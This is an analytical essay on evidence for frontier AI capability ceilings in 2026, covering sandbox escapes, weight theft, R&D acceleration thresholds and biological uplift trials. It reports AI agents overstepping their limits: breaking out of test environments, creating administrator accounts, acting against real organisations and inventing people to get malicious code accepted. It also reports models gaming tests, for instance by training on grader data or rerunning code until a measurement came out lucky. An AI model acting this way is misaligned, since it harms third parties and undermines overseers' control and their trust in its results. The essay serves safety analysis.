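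The benchmarks provided much less evidence about hundreds of agents working together. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and reported being surprised by parts of it. This is compatible with Epoch AI's argument, which is about whether the models were able to carry out the attack, not what they would choose to do with that ability.

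Many security specialists blame poor isolation instead. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier says the main lesson is that companies need better security, and that "OpenAI screwed up really badly". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and says only the autonomy was new. It also advises scepticism about the early reports, because a company that discloses such an incident is advertising how capable its model is.

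Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave thousands of agents access to one shared service that did not keep its users apart, and many of the agents also used the same login until early July. Staff saw an attack in progress and let the test continue. An environment with no route to the internet would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, however capable the models were.

But better isolation doesn't remove the need for a ceiling, because a sandbox only works against agents that can't break it. The July escape used a flaw that nobody else had reported, so OpenAI could not have fixed it by installing updates on time. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The engineers are probably right about why the agents got as far as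 they did, but the ceiling was still unjustified, since OpenAI was relying on its models being unable to do something its own agents had already done.

### AISI's and Anthropic's incidents

AISI also had an incident the same month, which it disclosed in August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters. Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

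Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour.

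The incident showed that AISI was wrong to assume agents would use the internet only for their task. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to, so this was not a second failure of the ceiling on escape. AISI says it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A developer makes the same mistake when it leaves a capability ceiling in place for too long.

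AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to three changes: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run, and designing them on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. It also said it would check that each task has a legitimate solution, because some agents had wrongly believed theirs had none. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made the three changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

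Anthropic had disclosed incidents before AISI did, as CyberScoop notes. In October 2026 it published a broader review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. These cases mostly concern what models are inclined to do when they have access and are much weaker evidence of whether they can break out of a closed environment.

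### Stealing weights and surviving outside

Developers can no longer reasonably claim that leading models can't break out of an ordinary test environment or into a real company's systems. They could still make a narrower claim about a particular sandbox, but they would need evidence from attacks on that sandbox by agents with large budgets and a way to share their discoveries.

The ceiling on weight theft has not failed in any of these incidents, but there is little evidence for it. RepliBench showed in 2025 that models could already get weights out of servers with simple defences. A leading developer's defences should be much stronger, so this doesn't show that a model could get past them. In July, the agents took credentials, data and source code from Hugging Face, but they had no obvious use for their own weights in solving ExploitGym, so the fact that they didn't steal them is only weak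 evidence that they couldn't have.

The agents' administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud makes this ceiling harder to defend. After the incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. A developer claiming that its model can't steal its weights would now have to show that agents with such access could not reach any copy. METR and Redwood Research can't determine from their investigation whether that was true here, because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach. If the developer relies on a separate barrier around the weights, the limit comes from the model's environment rather than its capabilities.

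The ceiling on independent survival has somewhat better evidence, because evaluators have directly tested some of the necessary skills and found weaknesses. In July, the models also ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents had left a program on Hugging Face's servers that carried out their instructions, but it did not contain a copy of the model. Their activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI responded on 20 July by removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shutting down the parts of its service that the agents used for messages, and nobody had to search outside computers for copies of the model.

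This evidence is ageing, though. The RepliBench results date from spring 2025, and AISI judged in December of that year that real attempts would probably fail. METR's November 2025 case against "rogue replication" relied partly on time horizons staying below 20 hours, which they no longer do.

The identity checks that models struggled with in RepliBench may also be avoidable. In July, agents used other people's accounts for storage and took over a customer's program on a commercial cloud service to relay their activity. An agent that can hijack computers may not need to rent them, so failing an identity check doesn't show that it couldn't survive. Hardware is a better reason to doubt that it could, because the largest models need many expensive chips, and a copy using someone else's would be hard to hide for long.

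For models with public weights, only the survival ceiling matters, because anyone can already copy them. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were unusually large advances, so open models may take longer to match them. Once they do, a developer won't be able to contain an escape as OpenAI did in July, by shutting down its own servers.

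## What replaces the evidence once a model passes every test?

A single incident can disprove the claim that models can't escape from a test environment. The claim that a model can't automate AI research is harder to disprove, because models take over the work gradually while people keep checking it. Anthropic defended this second claim for most of 2026. As its models passed the tests, it turned to staff surveys, examples of mistakes, one official's judgement and trends across many benchmarks.

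The ceiling matters because AI might speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. Models might then improve faster than anyone could test them or build safeguards.

### What failing the research tasks used to show

Anthropic tested models on small research tasks, such as the kernel task, where a new scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's speedup. These tasks were rule-out evaluations, meaning that a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research, because Anthropic thought the skills tested were likely prerequisites for doing so.

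Passing the tests shows much less than failing them, just as being unable to read rules someone out as a lawyer but being able to read doesn't qualify them. The tasks had clear goals and scores that software could calculate. Researchers also have to choose a question, decide whether a surprising result is real and manage weeks of work with no clear target. A model that passes may still be unable to do that, but the developer can no longer use the tests as evidence that it can't. The table shows four of the tasks, as Anthropic reported them in April 2026.

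| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's mark, in expert working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34-fold | 52-fold | over 4-fold = 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

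Mythos Preview still missed the 40-hour mark on the compiler task, but Anthropic said the suite no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold. That seems right, since falling short on one week-long programming job is weak evidence that a model can't speed up a laboratory.

The model also cheated in two new ways. In some runs of the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it, and in the language-model task, it moved the work outside the part of the program being timed. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores. By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tests on new models.

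### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a February 2026 survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported, inaccurately, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups, and one of the five never directly answered the question.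 METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in 1,000, so all 15 answers are compatible with a substantial risk. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that staff could judge such things accurately. It doubted their judgement most on how much a model they had barely used could improve with better elicitation.

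The wording may have encouraged low answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy at the time, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

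METR considered the small sample a minor issue. Even if the 15 were a random sample of research staff, up to 18% of all research staff could disagree despite the 15 agreeing, at 95% confidence.

The argument had two other gaps that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but said it lacked the expertise to check.

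METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if the original report had been its only evidence. Outside evidence persuaded it, including its own measurements of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

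This outside evidence is good, but it depends on months of public use, so it comes too late to support a release decision. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had already given its partners Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so a lack of public reports would also have been weaker evidence.

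METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also asked Anthropic to report how long each respondent had used the model, and to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as its algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

### Eighteen answers and some mistakes

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened in February, but it did not follow up this time.

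Before any follow-up, five of 16 people gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave one about a far stronger model. With samples this small, the true shares could be quite different. But the similarity suggests that the survey measures progress poorly, perhaps because staff expect more from a replacement as they get used to better models.

Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software interface worked. Both were wrong, and a single test would have settled the question. In a third, the model was supposed to make a program faster. It ran about 160 more experiments, many of them reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and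 recorded one as a new best.

These are weaknesses in a researcher, but they don't establish a capability ceiling. The model corrected some of the errors once someone questioned it, so software that required checks might prevent them. Anthropic replied that several full-time staff had been working on such problems for months, and that it did not expect better elicitation to solve them in general. That is useful evidence because it comes from people with a strong incentive to get more out of the model.

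Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how a model's abilities affect the company's risk assessment. After talking to employees and watching how they worked, the officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement is hard to show outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to be a test.

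### Looking for a bend in the trend

Anthropic also introduced a measure of how fast models are improving, which doesn't require anyone to judge a model's research. If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should improve faster than before. If there is no sign of this, the company can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing a large speed-up. Faster improvement could have other causes, so the company would still have to find out why it happened.

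The measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI. It combines results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its standard form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model can get an estimate without taking every test.

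Anthropic then plots its best models by date, fits one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and calculates

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.

A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, so it could not rule out a doubling the first time it used this test.

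The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough. Suppose a is 1. When a model's ability matches the benchmark's difficulty, one more point of ability raises the score from 50% to 73%. When the model is four points above the benchmark, another point raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few mislabelled answers could hide. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks had a difficulty below Mythos Preview's ability, so saturation affected the index too.

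The slope after the breakpoint also depends on very few models. Suppose scores used to rise by one point a month and have now risen by eight points in four months, which is twice the old rate. If the latest score is three points too high, the true ratio is 1.25, and if it is three points too low, the ratio is 2.75. Errors of this size are realistic, since the 95% interval for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, ran from about 4 points below the estimate to 7 above it. Waiting for more models would make the slope more certain, but by then the acceleration would have been under way for months.

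Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled its pace. Its researchers said in interviews that people had made the main advances with little help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries, and found the contributions real but smaller than people first thought.

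Another reason was that the index measures past progress. Any acceleration before Mythos Preview would have come from older models, so it wouldn't count against the new one. This is true, but it also means the index can't show that the new model won't speed up research.

### How much faster must researchers work?

Anthropic's remaining reason was that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain.

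Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much lower figure. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. In that simple model, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour may now be about 10-fold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

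To compare the estimates, we assume that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity. The table shows the resulting pace relative to progress without AI. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain from internal models.

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Pace with a 4-fold gain | Pace with a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (low end of Cotra's range) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
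| 9-fold (high end of Cotra's range) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 40-fold (Anthropic, April 2026) | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A 12-fold gain more than doubles progress on either of Cotra's figures, but not on Anthropic's. Self-reports are also a weak basis for the calculation, for the reasons METR gave about the February survey. A developer that supports the ceiling this way therefore needs good evidence about how much labour contributes to progress, but Anthropic published only its conclusion.

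### Harder tests, and other developers

Developers can also look for tests that models still fail. One outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished research problem whose solution required five insights. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to get as far as Mythos Preview did. The model was poor at judging its own ideas and too confident in its conclusions, but it was also short of time. The problem had a clear goal and fast feedback, so it may have been unusually easy to automate.

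Anthropic has since built CoBench, which tests models on problems that its engineers have already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at an earlier date, and has to find the cause of a fault. Another model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. CoBench is closer to real work than the old tasks, but diagnosing a known fault is only part of research, and models may saturate it too.

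Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and METR's assessments of OpenAI models also depend on tests that models can fail. A score below an alert threshold supports a ceiling only if the test is hard enough to make the score meaningful. METR's 2025 assessments relied largely on time horizons, which later became hard to measure because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Outsiders can check both approaches more easily than an officer's judgement, but saturation and cheating undermine both.

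### Changing the thresholds

The claim that Anthropic's evidence had to support was changing too. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular safety level. The third version of the policy puts more weight on regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from all the company's models, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic still has to say whether a model crosses a threshold, but it may explain this in less detail if it thinks its safeguards already keep the risk low.

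An overall assessment can be more informative than a test result, because it can describe how close a model is to a threshold and how well the safeguards work. It is also harder to check, because outsiders have no single result that would prove the company wrong.

The research threshold changed as well.

| Date (2026) | What would have counted as dangerous |
|---|---|
| February (staff survey) | The model could replace an entry-level researcher, given modest improvements |
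| April | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it |
| July | The model could replace all of them, or Anthropic observes or expects twice the fastest sustained progress it made without much AI help, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part |

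Because of these changes, Anthropic could be accused of raising the threshold as its models approach it. In February, the threshold was whether a model could replace one junior employee. Two months later, when one respondent thought a model already could, the threshold was whether it could replace the whole research staff or transform the pace of progress.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. It counts only acceleration caused by AI, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers. It replaced the old entry-level threshold with a similar one for a different danger, that a misaligned model with wide access might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic accepts that several past models meet this new threshold, and it assesses their risk separately.

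The July wording is stricter in that it compares progress with the fastest period, which makes a doubling harder to reach. It is looser in that it counts expected progress, so Anthropic can act before the benchmarks show that progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the policy also requires a trend that would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

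The threshold for novel weapons fits the charge better. It covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, the threshold already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said it was concerned instead with help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an updated threshold in August.

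Anthropic's reason is sensible, because a threshold that every useful model crosses doesn't separate safe models from dangerous ones. But Anthropic interpreted the threshold's wording narrowly while assessing a model that crossed the threshold on a literal reading, and changed the wording afterwards. Readers can see this because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger safeguards than it gave weaker models, without declaring that the two had crossed the threshold, so less depended on whether it declared that they had.

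Here too, the evidence has shifted from test scores to expert judgement. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 matched top human performers at designing biological sequences in a test lasting a few hours. It based its claim of inability on expert reports that the model rarely had original ideas, judged strategy poorly and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Anthropic was modestly less confident because the experts had used a helpful-only version, which it suspected was somewhat weaker in these respects than the released model.

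*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with the next model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't cross the weapons threshold, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would cross it. Without a number set in advance, each small improvement can look acceptable next to the last. This criticism is stronger than the complaint about wording, because it would apply even if Anthropic never changed its policy.

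### Is progress already twice as fast?

In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. In September, it said Mythos 5.1 was above the historical trend but on roughly the same trend as models since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration. This is only partly reassuring, because the threshold compares progress with a period before AI helped much, so a steady trend could still be twice as fast as the old one.

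Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. It also covered two models that Anthropic does not plan to release but could use in its own research. METR reviewed the unredacted version and, as Zinner reports, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, which is too close to 2 for such a rough measure to distinguish. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

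METR also spent 11 weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

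*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is broadly consistent with Anthropic's claim in April that people had made the main advances behind Mythos Preview, but suggests that this explanation became insufficient within months. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

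Zinner compared three versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and its position changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

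The day before, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced two versions of a new model that differ only in their safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic said it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz rejects that conclusion, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole. But the doubling test measures the pace of progress across models, so clearing one model is weak evidence of whether the company has crossed the threshold. The filing matters more for safety. Anthropic has kept a tentative ceiling for Mythos 5.2 but can no longer use the research threshold to argue that AI isn't dramatically speeding up its work.

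Outsiders can't check this determination any better than the earlier claims of inability. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, saying that confidential information could help other developers move faster.

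## What do developers do when they can no longer rule a capability out?

A developer that can no longer defend a ceiling can withhold the model, limit who uses it, or release it with safeguards strong enough for a model that has the capability. AI companies first faced this choice over biological weapons. In 2024 they could point to trials in which models had given people little help. By August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models without claiming that those models were below the ceiling.

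### The trials behind the biological ceiling

These trials measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people could get from other sources such as the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran with models from summer 2023. Fifteen teams wrote plans for a fictional attack. The 12 main teams had three members each, and each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four of these teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two chatbots. Three extra teams with different backgrounds could use a chatbot too.

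Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the scores as

viability = √(biological score × operational score),

so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work. The teams with chatbots did not write significantly better plans (p = 0.64, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026)).

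Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with. But they did not measure how far beyond it was, so nobody could work out a safety margin from the result. They also thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than the chatbots did. With only four internet-only teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

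OpenAI described a larger trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of written answers, on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

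According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. Many comparisons will probably produce some differences by chance, so OpenAI used a standard correction that divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but for a ceiling, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. OpenAI itself warned that significance tests are a poor guide here for that reason.

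Anthropic also found no significant uplift in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. These results were reasonable evidence that the models of the time gave no dramatic help with written plans. In March, Walsh (2024) warned against treating the RAND and OpenAI findings as conclusive. Those findings also provided little evidence about later models.

### Written tests and laboratory work

In early 2025, models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory problems in each expert's specialty. This removed one argument for the ceiling, because developers could no longer say their models lacked the knowledge. But METR (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether a novice could use this knowledge in a laboratory.

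Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

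The largest laboratory trial found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading models with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks.

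In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results. The 77 included biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The table compares their forecasts with what happened.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: completed the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Result: completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
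| Result: completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no detectable difference. Participants with AI did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

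So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Even for a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The result is good evidence against very large uplift on single tasks for novices using mid-2025 chatbots, but much weaker evidence against a doubling of the completion rate.

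The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to build one or obtain materials. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and no software built to guide them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

The two 2026 trials measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift figures from written tests with figures from laboratories, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. It also recommends separate figures for different users, since an organised group can do more with the same information than one person can. The ceiling that has held up best is therefore limited to novices doing physical work, and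 even that one may be going out of date. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, which the 2025 participants' chatbots were not set up to do.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards in May 2025, nine months before the laboratory results came out. Its policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. In Anthropic's trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants, so the ratios are rough.

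Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it had done so for every earlier model. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters for a narrow set of requests about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time without these safeguards.

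OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and in August with the reasoning version of GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level.

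These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Developers had previously required stronger safeguards only when they had strong evidence that a model was dangerous, but now they required them unless they had strong evidence that it was safe. This is a better rule when tests are this imprecise, because an unnecessary filter leads to refusals for some users, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe.

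A developer can use the rule only if it can apply the safeguards. Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss. Filters on OpenAI's servers would not have covered downloaded copies, so the company had to argue that gpt-oss was below High even after worst-case fine-tuning. A developer that wants to publish weights still needs to argue for a ceiling, so it has a reason to hope that its tests will support one.

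Anthropic has since treated its leading models as able to help with known weapons, instead of reopening the question for each one. In June 2026 it announced that its Mythos-class models posed a substantial risk of uplift in biology and hacking. It was no longer certain that its narrow biology filters were enough, because it had become concerned about attackers with substantial resources as well as novices, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted laboratory results for modified viral shells better than AI systems built specifically for proteins. Anthropic therefore widened the filters to cover most requests about biology and chemistry.

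### The burden on the safeguards

Once a developer assumes that its model has an ability, most of the argument rests on whether the safeguards work. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could give dangerous help, and that its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 serious attempts to get it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3%.

The figure rises to 1% if the developer then learns that the model definitely has the ability, but to 3% if it learns instead that the safeguards stop only 90 attempts in 100. In this example, checking the safeguards matters more than settling whether the model is over the threshold. The threshold question also matters less for the decision, because the developer has already done what crossing the threshold would require.

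Developers still have to measure what a model can do, though, because how strong the safeguards need to be depends on who could gain from the model and how much, as Anthropic's wider filters show. There is usually also a higher threshold, such as help with novel weapons, and if a developer stopped testing, its model could pass that threshold without the developer noticing.

The claim that safeguards work is also a kind of ceiling, on what attackers can do. It has the same weakness, because one success can refute it and failures never quite prove it. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to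 prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

Repeated attempts matter here too, since filters that stop 99% of independent attempts will probably let at least one of 100 through. But the developer can see the failed attempts. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one widely, and it now keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests may be adequate only if the developer reviews the record and closes suspicious accounts quickly.

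There is some evidence that earlier safeguards were weak. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse. They used a range of 2025 models, many of which had weaker filters than Fable 5, and they were answering test questions rather than planning an attack. Still, those models' refusals would have given a developer little protection against misuse.

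Stronger filters also have a drawback. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The share must have been far higher for biologists, since the filters covered most of their field.

### Restricted release

A developer can also release a model only to users it trusts. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that defend or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

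A restricted release depends on a claim that the model *can* do something dangerous. Such claims also need checking, because a company may exaggerate: a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on two skills: finding flaws in software and turning known flaws into working attacks.

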